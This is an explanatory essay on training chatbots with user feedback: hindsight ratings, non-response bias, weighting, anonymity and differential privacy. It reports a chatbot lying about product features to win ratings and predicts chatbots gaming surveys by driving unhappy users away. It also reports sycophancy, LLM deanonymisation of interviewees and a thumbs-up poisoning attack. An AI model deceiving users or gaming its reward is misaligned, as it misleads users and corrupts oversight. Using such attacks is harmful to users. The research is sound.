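Ordinary RLHF skips the third step. The researchers used the large language model Llama-3.1-70B as both the customer and the simulator, and collected 10,000 comparisons for training. They defined the customer's true utility as 0 if he bought nothing and −1 if his purchase lacked the feature he needed. If it had the feature, his utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price he paid.

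When the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, ratings and utility rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

The team then tested trained chatbots with 200 real people, who rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

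| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to survey users at the end of a chat. Users gave the two chatbots nearly the same rating, although one left its users much worse off. The last three rows are encouraging because they suggest that hindsight training needn't lower immediate satisfaction much.

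The method depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do less damage than a user's because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. Encouragement that raises the woman's estimate from 50% to 80%, for example, would no longer raise the reward. But the simulator's own mistakes still affect the reward. If it wrongly predicts that most sisters apologise after an angry message, training will favour "send the message", just as the five-minute ratings did.

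Keeping the simulator independent is also much harder when the subject is someone's life. When the simulator is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. That works in a shop, where a table lists the features of every television. But all the information about the sister comes from the conversation, in the words of a woman who is furious with her and whom the chatbot may have made angrier. The simulator therefore needs the conversation to have any information about the quarrel, but including it may introduce the same false picture. Liang and colleagues also say that outcomes that unfold in several stages will need more adaptive simulations.

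### When an immediate answer is good enough

Immediate ratings can still be useful where people can judge success at once, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. A programmer who asks for a function can run it before rating the answer, so her rating reflects the outcome rather than a forecast that the chatbot could inflate.

How far a user's immediate rating can be trusted depends on whether she can check what she cares about, and the type of task is only a rough guide to that. A function may pass her test and still have a security hole, and a summary may omit the one contract clause the reader needed. The shoppers couldn't check a television's resolution before they rated the chatbot, even though resolution is a plain fact. Liang and colleagues found that the shoppers' immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but found no significant correlation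 for the other one. Immediate ratings seem to be more trustworthy when the system is already honest, which limits their use in training a system to be honest.

Some questions are better asked at the end of the conversation. If the chatbot talked down to the woman or ignored half of what she wrote, she knows it straight away and may have forgotten it in a month. A developer could reasonably ask right away whether the chatbot treated her with respect, and ask about the decision later.

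### What waiting doesn't fix

A month later, the woman will remember the argument with her sister far better than what the chatbot wrote. If it advised her to wait and she sent the message anyway, she may recall only that she asked a chatbot and things went badly. People in the shopping study gave their second rating in the same session, so the study didn't measure this kind of forgetting.

Late approval can also reflect the person more than the advice. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but the gap was just as large among those who had only talked about their hobbies. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want.

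People's standards also change. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships on five consecutive days with a chatbot that either had or lacked information about the user. Repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. A developer who compared Friday's ratings with Monday's could easily attribute a change caused by familiarity to a new feature. A control group guards against this mistake. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, compares how people with and without the app change by weeks two, four and six, and includes everyone assigned to the app, however little they use it.

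Using a chatbot can change the standard by which a person judges it, and a control group can't restore the old one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their interactions with other people, though they spent no less time with them. The researchers' analysis suggests that the AI had come closer to the people in participants' lives as a source of feeling understood. They also mention that participants may simply have come to think less of the people they had discussed. In either case, someone may rate the chatbot higher because she now finds her friends disappointing.

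The hardest case is a user who never finds out that the advice was bad. Suppose the chatbot persuades the woman that her sister has exploited her all her life. She may then take a month of silence as proof, feel glad to be rid of her sister, and rate the advice 5. The chatbot has changed U, her view of what counts as a good result, as well as b, her forecast. Events will correct the forecast but may never correct the view. In the study of disempowerment, most of the Claude users who had acted on conspiracy theories likewise went on believing them.

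Many people also never answer a late survey. In the UK trial, about 95% of participants returned for the follow-up after two to three weeks, but only 439 (37.1%) of the 1,182 Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* returned after a year, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. That study applied a statistical correction for the missing people, which relies on assumptions about how they would have answered.

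## Who answers when answering is voluntary

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users would rate it 5 on a survey and the other 40% would rate it 2. If everyone answered, the average would be 3.8. If only one user in ten answered, it would still be about 3.8, provided that happy and unhappy users were equally likely to respond. But if 10% of the happy users and only 2% of the unhappy ones respond, the average rises to about 4.65, although nobody is better off.

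This is non-response bias, an error that arises because the people who answer a survey differ from the people who don't. If s is a user's score and p is the chance that she replies, the developer sees

observed mean = E[ p · s ] / E[ p ]

where E is the average over all users, including the silent ones. In the example, the top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.10 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.316, and the bottom is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068. Rearranging the formula separates the true average from the error:

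observed mean = E[ s ] + Cov( p, s ) / E[ p ]

The covariance, Cov(p, s), is positive when users with higher scores are more likely to reply, and zero when replying is unrelated to the score. A low response rate alone therefore doesn't bias the average, but it increases the bias from a given covariance because E[p] is smaller.

### When recorded traits are enough

Whether a developer can correct the error depends on why the answers are missing. Data are missing at random if recorded traits explain all the systematic differences between the people who replied and those who didn't. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) adds a second condition, that everyone has some chance of replying. Suppose phone users are less happy than laptop users and reply less often, but happy and unhappy phone users reply equally often. The developer can then average each group's answers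 separately and weight each average by the group's share of all users.

Data are missing not at random if, among people with the same recorded traits, the chance of replying still depends on the score. For example, two women of the same age, on the same phone, might ask the same question about a sister. If the one whose sister has stopped speaking to her closes the survey, nothing in the records distinguishes her from the one who answers. The developer can't tell from the survey alone whether data are missing in this way, because that would require the missing scores.

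### Who answers in practice

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, describe a large recommender system at Google whose users answered roughly 2% of the satisfaction surveys they saw. As in the example, the response rate rose with the satisfaction score, and the researchers treat the unanswered surveys as data missing not at random.

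Chatbot feedback is about as sparse. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Nobody had asked them to, so these aren't strictly response rates. The study also tried to infer satisfaction from what the developers typed. This covers many more turns but is probably biased too, since unhappy developers often have to write something to get a better reply.

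The direction of the bias can therefore change with the way a company collects feedback. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) gives the example of a feedback button, which satisfied and dissatisfied users will click more often than neutral ones. Asking people directly brings in some who would never have clicked the button and annoys others. Serious complaints may also go elsewhere. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when a scenario involved an unhelpful answer, but some looked for another way to give feedback when the answer seemed potentially harmful. A user who thinks a chatbot has wrecked her relationship with her sister might look for a complaints form instead, and the thumbs data would not include her bad rating.

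The trend in the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed is hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. Claude may well have improved, but the mix of rated conversations also changed, with software development making up a shrinking share.

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that used language processing on students' evaluations of teaching, and only 22 of them (5.2%) discussed or analysed non-response bias.

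### Raising the score by changing who answers

Companies often test a new version of a product by randomly assigning users to the old or new one and comparing survey scores. Yildiz and colleagues at Google showed that, even with random assignment, this comparison can mislead if the new version changes who replies. In their simulation, the two groups were equally satisfied, but 15% of users replied in the new-version group and 9% in the old-version group. Among those who replied, the share of satisfied users was about 7 percentage points higher in the new-version group, so the new version appeared to be an improvement.

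A reward model trained on survey answers predicts only the scores of people who reply. Suppose a man who is thinking of quitting his job is getting annoyed with the chatbot. If it wishes him luck and ends the conversation before the survey is due, he may close the window, and the low score he would have given never enters the training data. Long, circular replies could have the same effect by wearing him out until he ignores the survey. Training would reinforce either habit if that habit raised the average score among the people who still answered.

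A developer can change this incentive by giving silence a score of its own. The table applies three rules to the 60/40 example.

| How silence counts | Everyone replies at 10% | Unhappy users drop to 2% | Happy users rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 3.80 | 4.65 | 4.25 |
| Scored as 3 | 3.08 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
| Scored as 1 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.52 |

Under the first two rules, the chatbot's reward rises when unhappy users skip the survey. Scoring a skipped survey as 1 removes that gain, but any answer above 1 then scores higher than no answer, so the chatbot can raise its reward by pestering happy users to respond.

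Selection can also work more slowly, by driving people away. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news recommender that tries to predict what its users will click. Users whose interests didn't match the top article became less likely to come back, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left. The researchers built this drift into the simulation, so it can't show that real services behave this way. They found that when an outer procedure repeatedly copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders, both accuracy and user turnover rose faster. A company that tries out several chatbots for a month and keeps the one with the best survey score is running a similar procedure, even if it never trains any of them to drive people away.

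Both results come from simulations, so the idea that a deployed chatbot will raise its reward by discouraging dissatisfied users from answering is still a prediction. A developer who watches only the average rating could easily miss this, because the average would rise. She should at least track the response rate too, and be suspicious of a new version that raises or lowers it.

### Weighting the answers

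Inverse propensity weighting tries to undo the imbalance by giving more weight to answers that were less likely to arrive. The propensity is p, the chance of replying, and the weighted average over the people who replied is

weighted mean = Σ ( s_i / p_i ) / Σ ( 1 / p_i )

Of the 1,000 users in the example, about 60 happy and 8 unhappy ones reply. Each happy answer gets a weight of 1/0.10 = 10 and each unhappy answer a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The 60 answers then stand for 600 people and the 8 answers for 400, which brings the average back to 3.8.

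But eight people now represent 400, so chance has a large effect. If 5 unhappy users reply, the weighted average is 4.12, and if 11 do, it is 3.57. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) shows that the variance of such estimates depends on 1/p, and analyses a common remedy called clipping, which sets a minimum value for p. With a minimum of 5%, each unhappy answer gets a weight of 20. The average then varies less, but it is typically about 4.37 instead of 3.8.

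Christakopoulou and colleagues used clipped weights in a working product. They trained one neural network to predict both a user's survey score and whether the user would reply, and used the second prediction to weight the first. It predicted scores better than an unweighted model in the parts of the data where people seldom replied. In a live test, it also reduced dissatisfying use of the recommender overall, especially among users with low response rates, although dissatisfying use rose slightly among the most frequent responders. This is decent evidence that weighting helps, but the offline comparison could check predictions only against answers people had given, so it can't show how well the model predicts the views of people who never answer.

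The arithmetic above also assumed that the developer knows p. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) points out that p can depend on recorded features, on hidden ones and on the rating itself. If happy and unhappy users look alike in the records, the developer will estimate p as 6.8% for everyone. All answers then get the same weight, and the average stays at 4.65. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) notes that a wrong model of who replies leaves the weighted estimate biased. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes finding appropriate propensities as a major challenge. Training makes this harder because updating the chatbot may change who replies, which would make the earlier propensities wrong.

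### Hearing from the silent

Better sampling deals with the problem earlier. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they already used surveys about single items. The paper sees an advantage in showing these surveys to a random sample of users, because a small fraction of users produces most clicks and other engagement, and people can game those signals.

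Inviting users at random stops both the chatbot and its keenest users from choosing who gets the survey. To keep the invitations random, the developer should draw the sample before the conversation starts and send the survey even to people who leave after one message. But people still decide whether to answer, so if 2% of a perfectly random sample replies, those respondents are self-selected.

Reminders and payment can raise that share, and they are most informative when the developer targets a random sample of nonrespondents. In the example, 932 of the 1,000 users don't reply. Suppose the developer picks 100 of them at random, reminds and pays them, and nearly all answer. Their average would be about 3.74. Weighting that average by 932 and the original respondents' average by 68 gives 3.8 again. One of the methods in *Recommendations as Treatments* for estimating p needs a small sample of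 ratings without self-selection, and this follow-up could supply it. However, payment may attract people who rush through the form, and repeated requests can put others off.

If the developer can't reach the people who didn't answer, it can still calculate how wrong the average might be. If all 932 of them had answered 1, the true average would be 1.25, and if they had all answered 5, it would be 4.98. On a five-point scale, the gap between these bounds is four points times the share of people who didn't answer. The bounds are therefore almost useless for a pop-up that 7% of people answer, but informative for a study like the UK advice trial, where about 95% of participants returned and the gap would be 0.2 points.

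One form of RL uses similar pessimism. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents whose actions can affect whether they see their reward. If a human supervisor leaves the room, for example, the scores stop but the task stays the same. Their algorithm makes the agent try to observe every reward it can, then treats any reward it has never seen as the lowest possible. A chatbot trained like this would gain nothing from a type of conversation that always ends before the survey. But the pessimism doesn't cover rewards the agent sees only occasionally, and the theory assumes that any reward the agent does see is the true one. If 2% of unhappy users answered the survey, some of them out of politeness, the algorithm wouldn't treat the missing scores as the lowest possible, and it would treat the polite scores as accurate.

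### People missing from every wave

Weighting survey responses cannot correct for people who had no chance of replying. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 4,000 users, conducted for a study centred on ChatGPT's voice mode. The survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode had at first been available only on mobile devices. The paper lists this as a limitation, since anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone could not have seen the questions.

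People who have left a service are also missing from its pop-up surveys, and it isn't clear whether their absence raises or lowers the score. The man may have stopped using the chatbot because it helped him decide about his job, and the woman because she sent the angry message and lost her relationship with her sister. To survey them both, a developer needs contact details collected before they left or a sample recruited outside the product. The year-long survey of Character.AI users reached some people who had stopped using it.

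People in distress may be missing from the ratings for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as suicidal thoughts or complete isolation, in about one in 300 interactions. Someone in that state may have no energy for a survey, and a developer may reasonably decide not to show one. By November 2025, about 4% of rated Claude interactions involved moderate vulnerability, so some people under strain do leave ratings. But that figure doesn't show what share of vulnerable people leave ratings, or whether the worst off are among them.

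Even with answers from every user, the average would barely reflect harm to the few in crisis. If one user in 300 went from a 5 to a 1 and everyone else stayed the same, the mean would fall by about 0.013. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot harms people in crisis has to study them separately.

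## What anonymising the answers gives and takes away

Some people would answer a survey more honestly if nobody could trace the answer back to them. For example, someone thinking of quitting their job may be using a chatbot their employer pays for, and may not want the employer to learn that it helped them decide. A developer can promise anonymity, but there are several ways to anonymise answers, and they leave the developer with very different data.

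| Arrangement | What the developer holds | What it can do with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous collection | Scores that arrive without a name, account or conversation | Compare versions of the chatbot |
| Removal of names | Scores and conversations, minus names and similar details | Reward particular replies |
| Aggregate-only reporting | Averages for groups of users | Compare versions of the chatbot |
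| Differential privacy | Answers or results with random noise added | Either, but less precisely |

Removing names is the easiest way for a developer to anonymise the answers and still train on them, because it leaves each score attached to its conversation, as training a reward model requires. But it protects people only weakly, because the conversation itself can identify them.

In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave the 125 interviews with scientists to language models, one of which could search the web. Twenty-four of the interviews mentioned published work, and Li linked six of those to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The participants had agreed to publication, and Anthropic told Li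 that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including cases where the search only narrowed the interviewee down to a few people, such as a paper's co-authors. Neither count measures how many people the models missed. To measure that, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They then masked names and other named entities in a sample of the interviews whose subjects the models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Most chatbot users have less about them online, so a stranger would find them harder to identify. But it would be much easier for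 an employer to work out which of 30 employees is thinking of quitting.

Averages can also give people away. Suppose the ratings of 20 employees average 4.00, and the average rises to 4.11 when one of them withdraws her answer. The totals are 80 and 78, so she gave a 2. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single answer. A procedure R is ε-differentially private if, for any two answers y and y′ that a person might give and any set S of possible results,

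P[ R(y) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ R(y′) ∈ S ]

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) analyses two versions of differential privacy for reward learning. In the central version, the developer collects the true answers and adds noise to what it computes from them. In the local version, the developer receives only noisy answers.

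### Whether people answer more honestly

Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, distinguish three reasons why people distort their answers: fear of material consequences, such as losing a job; worry about what others will think; and the wish to keep a good opinion of themselves. Anonymity helps with the first two. But a woman who doesn't want to admit to herself that she relies on a chatbot for every difficult message may still report feeling in charge of her choices on an anonymous form.

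The best evidence on whether anonymity makes people more candid comes from a survey of 611 British military personnel in Iraq. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, gave every second person an anonymous form and asked the others for their name, service number and address. On the anonymous forms, 4.8% of people (15) reported symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.7% (5) on the named ones. Symptoms of more common mental disorders were also somewhat more frequent on the anonymous forms, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

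An American study found a larger gap. According to Fox News, just over 4% of returning troops met the criteria for depression or PTSD on their standard health assessments, but 12% did on an anonymous questionnaire. The British researchers had promised everyone that commanders wouldn't see individual answers, while the American assessments were part of the soldiers' official screening. This may partly explain why the American gap was larger, because people have less need for anonymity when they trust the person who reads their answers.

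More privacy doesn't always produce more disclosure, though. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 324 American veterans to three kinds of postal survey. The first had an identifying code on the form. The second had the code only on the envelope, which staff separated from the form on arrival. In the third and most private, veterans returned an unmarked form and a separate coded postcard. Among those who replied, 14.8% of the first group, 33.3% of the second and 13.6% of the third reported sexual abuse, so the rate was not highest in the most private group.

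The groups of respondents also differed. About 65% of the envelope group had made a mental health visit in the past year, compared with 33% of the postcard group. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that each design attracted different people, so a higher rate of disclosure needn't be more accurate. With only 61 to 69 respondents per group, the differences may also be partly due to chance.

The evidence for satisfaction is thinner. Feedback Labs (2021) published a consultant's account of a nonprofit that asked clients the same three questions by text message, with their identities known, and on anonymous tablets in its offices. Average scores were lower on the tablets for all three questions. But the people who answered on a tablet may have differed from those who replied to a text.

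If politeness added half a point to every score, it wouldn't harm training, because all replies would benefit equally. But people are probably more polite when rating a warm, personal chatbot than a brisk one, and training would then reward warmth for the wrong reason. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the same problem in experiments, where a treatment can change which answer seems socially desirable. Anonymity could reduce this distortion, although none of these studies asked people to rate a chatbot.

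How candidly users answer depends on whether they believe they are anonymous, even if that belief is wrong. *The online survey in qualitative research* describes a "felt anonymity" that online surveys can create even though the software can record IP addresses. A developer could therefore get honest answers without protecting users' identities, and someone who discloses distress on such a form wouldn't know that she risks being identified.

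Real anonymity also gives a chatbot less information for targeting individuals. If the developer stores scores with accounts, training could teach the chatbot which users respond to flattery. Without that link, the chatbot can learn about users only from what they type, but that may still be enough to recognise the gullible ones, even if they are just 2% of users.

### What the developer can no longer see

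The woman who wrote the angry message to her sister might rate the chatbot's advice 5 after five minutes and 2 after a month. In a fully anonymous survey, the developer wouldn't know that the same person gave both ratings, or that both were about a quarrel. Fear and colleagues say a main reason to keep using named surveys is that they let researchers follow people over time. They add that names help prevent duplicates, which were a risk in a war zone where both soldiers and researchers kept moving.

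Anonymity also means that nobody can contact a person who reports suicidal thoughts. *Ethical Issues and Challenges Regarding the Use of Mental Health Questionnaires* discusses this problem in research studies. A chatbot survey could show everyone a crisis line number, but nobody could check on the person who needed it.

The most serious loss for training is probably the ability to see who gains and who loses. Suppose an update to the chatbot raises the wellbeing score of 98% of users by 0.1 points and lowers that of the other 2% by 3 points. The mean changes by

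0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.098 − 0.06 = +0.038

Suppose an update slightly raises the average score among a million users, but 20,000 of them drop from a 5 to a 2. A developer who receives only averages will see a small improvement and release the update. Anonymous individual scores would help a little because they would show more 2s, but new users or a bad week could also add 2s. To find the harm reliably, the developer has to compare each person's scores before and after the update, or know which group to average separately. But the smaller the group, the easier it is to work out how any one member answered.

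### Adding noise to each answer

Randomised response is the simplest form of local differential privacy. It could be applied to a survey question such as "Did this conversation leave you more able to make your own decision?"

1. The user chooses yes or no on her phone.
2. The phone sends her true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25.
3. The developer receives the answers and calculates q, the share that say yes.
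4. It corrects q for the noise to estimate p, the share of users whose true answer is yes.

The correction works because yes answers come from two sources, users who mean yes and users whose no was flipped:

q = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

estimate of p = (q − 0.25) / 0.5 = 2q − 0.5

If 110 of 200 answers are yes, q is 0.55 and the estimate is 0.60. The developer learns roughly how many users felt able to decide but can't be sure whether any particular user did.

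*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies this method to preference labels and gives the probability of a true answer as e^ε / (e^ε + 1). Setting this to 0.75 gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A recorded yes is then three times as likely from someone who means yes as from someone who means no. If an employer thought there was an even chance that the man meant yes, seeing a recorded yes would raise that estimate to 75%.

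The price is precision. With 200 users and a true rate of one half, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors, is

without noise: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

with noise: 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.071

The developer needs four times as many users to make up for the noise, and many more than that when the harm is rare. If 2% of users would truthfully say that a conversation left them worse off, the noise raises the standard error for 200 users from about 0.010 to 0.062, which is three times the 2% rate. Making up for that takes about 39 times as many users, so this method protects a small minority's answers partly by making the minority harder to detect.

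Repeated surveys weaken the protection. If the phone adds fresh noise every week and the man's true answer stays the same, that answer will appear in about 7 or 8 of 10 weekly reports, so the employer can guess it with some confidence. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that privacy methods for RLHF usually protect single labels rather than people. When randomised response has to protect everything a user contributes, its error grows with the square root of the number of labels per user.

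The noise also protects only the answer. The privacy definition in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024), for instance, covers users' labels and treats the rest of the data as fixed. A developer could randomise the man's rating and still store everything he wrote about his boss.

In older surveys, people did the randomising themselves, for example by tossing a coin. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) found in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults that respondents were unable or unwilling to randomise properly. Bursztyn and colleagues add that the procedure can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Letting the phone randomise solves the practical problem, but users then have to trust the software, and those who don't may be no more candid than before.

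### False and coordinated answers

If a survey can't detect duplicates, one person can answer many times. If 200 honest answers average 3.8 and a rival company's employee adds 20 ratings of 1, the average falls to about 3.55. Randomised response makes manipulation easier, because a dishonest user can ignore the noise and send the answer he wants. Suppose the true rate of yes answers is one half. Replacing 10 of 200 honest users with people who always send yes raises an ordinary estimate from 0.50 to 0.525, but raises the noise-corrected estimate to 0.55.

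When the answers train a model, an attacker can use them to target particular behaviour. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user with no special access who gets a chatbot to make false claims some of the time and gives a thumbs up when it does. After training on 2,000 items, 10% of which were such feedback, the model chose an invented claim about a fictional animal in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. In another experiment, adding 100 malicious items to 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose fake financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them.

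The effect was usually much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Even when half of 10,000 items were malicious, false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended replies. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after training with 10% malicious feedback. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the filters that companies may use. The study shows that attackers can use thumbs ratings to change a model's behaviour, but not how much feedback they would need to change a commercial chatbot.

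It's also unclear whether the share or the number of malicious answers matters more. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number, so a larger survey wouldn't necessarily dilute an attack. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites PoisonBench, a benchmark that showed a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preference data and the effect. Someone who can alter the stored answers may need to change only a few. In *SAFER* (2025), flipping between 0.5% and 5% of preference labels, chosen for their relevance to safety, made a reward model substantially worse at judging safety but left it good at judging ordinary chat. An outsider who fills in surveys couldn't choose labels so precisely.

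Hillel and colleagues describe an attack that uses an ordinary account, so attaching names to answers wouldn't be enough to stop it. But a developer who can tell accounts apart can limit how many answers each one contributes. If the limit were one a month, an attacker would need 100 accounts to send 100 malicious answers in a month.

### Designs in between

The postal survey with a separate postcard was an early attempt to learn who had replied without learning what they said. Its weakness was that a veteran could return two forms, or only the postcard. A one-time digital token solves most of this. With a technique called a blind signature, it works as follows:

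1. The user's phone creates a random number and disguises it.
2. The developer checks that the account is eligible for the survey and signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The user submits her answer with the signed number. The developer checks the signature and rejects any number it has already seen.

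The token lets the developer check that an eligible user answered only once, without revealing which user it was. An IP address or the time of submission might still identify the user, so the answers should go through a separate service and arrive in batches. Tokens can't prevent one person from answering through many accounts, or a thousand real users from agreeing to give the same score.

A token can also carry a little information about the user's group. Murdoch and colleagues did this on paper by printing a short code on each form before posting it. One code could mean that a veteran was at least 50, had served in the Army and received disability benefits, a description that fits many thousands of people. The codes let the researchers compare those who replied with those who didn't, even in the anonymous group. A chatbot developer could use a code for users who asked the new version about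 a relationship, and might then find a harm that doesn't show up in the overall average. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and a code that is too detailed would identify people.

Following someone over time requires linking her answers. *Application of a New Method for Linking Anonymous Survey Data* tested a way to do this with surveys of soldiers who had returned from Iraq. A chatbot survey could give each user a random code that stays on her phone and is sent with every answer. The developer could then see that the same person gave a 5 and later a 2, but a long series of answers might reveal who she is.

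Training on particular replies requires linking each score to its conversation. The developer may already have the original chat stored under the user's account, which gives it an advantage over any other attacker. If so, it can match the text returned with a score to the stored chat and identify the user, however carefully the survey was anonymised. A trusted intermediary, such as a university, could hold the scores and conversations, train the reward model and return only the model, perhaps with noise added during training. Users would then have to trust the intermediary to keep the data safe and to refuse if the developer asks to see the answers behind a bad score.

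## Turning a few answers into a reward

Even if every score stays attached to the conversation it rates, a developer will have far too few scores to train on directly. Developers of recommender systems have the same shortage, and they have been training on surveys for longer than chatbot developers have. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that viewers click on fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, so at most about one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

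To get a reward for the other 9,999 views, developers usually go through five steps:

1. Sample some views, or some conversations, for the survey.
2. Ask the question and match each answer to the item it rates.
3. Fit a model that predicts the answer, and apply it to every interaction. Filling in missing answers like this is called imputation.
4. Combine the predicted answer with other rewards.
5. Train the policy to raise the combined reward.

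The policy chooses videos in a recommender and replies in a chatbot. The third step is the same in both, because a chatbot's reward model also predicts the answers that users didn't give. Meta has done this for chatbots with a model that predicts users' Love Reactions.

### Choosing what to ask

Simple questions get more answers. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) cites a Netflix test in which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down prompt drew about three times as many ratings as a five-star one. A thumbs rating contains less information than a star rating, but developers may discard the extra detail anyway. Google and Meta have both collected ratings from 1 to 5 and reduced them to satisfied or not satisfied before fitting a model. If a wellbeing survey did the same and counted 4 and 5 as satisfied, a user's drop from 5 to 4 would not change the reward.

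The rule for showing the survey also affects which experiences get rated. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, which makes the answers better informed but leaves out videos that people skip right away. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey at Meta that could appear whether people had watched a video or skipped it. A chatbot that surveyed people only after ten messages would get no ratings for conversations they gave up on after three.

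Developers can also focus their questions where the answers might change a decision. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* considers a company that has to pick five recipes. More ratings of the recipes near fifth place might change the selection, while more ratings of the clear favourites won't. In its experiments, asking about the most uncertain items did no better than spreading the questions evenly. For a chatbot, the most useful answers would probably concern replies that the reward model scores almost equally. But targeting those replies makes the sample non-random, so the developer has to correct for that before reporting an average.

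### Predicting the missing answers

The clearest account of imputation comes from Google, where several of the researchers who had studied response rates built a recommender that trains on predicted satisfaction. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version. A later version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, appeared at the ECML PKDD conference in 2025.

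They had good reason to use surveys. In more than two million surveyed interactions, people who had watched or read the same proportion of an item often gave it very different ratings. But only about one engagement signal in thousands came with a rating. The team therefore added a second output, the imputation network, to the neural network that chooses items. Its inputs are a summary of what the user has done so far, the context (such as the time of day and type of device) and a description of the item. Its output, ŝ, is the probability that the user would rate the item 4 or 5. Training minimises the logistic loss

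loss = −[ s · log ŝ + (1 − s) · log(1 − ŝ) ]

where s is 1 if the user gave a 4 or 5 and 0 if she gave a 1, 2 or 3. A confident wrong prediction costs the most. If ŝ is 0.9 and the user was satisfied, the loss is about 0.1, but if she wasn't, it is about 2.3.

Most answers were favourable, so a network could do fairly well by predicting a favourable answer every time. To prevent this, the researchers gave each unfavourable answer three or five times the weight of a favourable one, then adjusted the predicted probabilities to match the true mix of answers. They also trained the parts of the network that the two outputs share on the much larger record of behaviour, and not on the scarce survey data.

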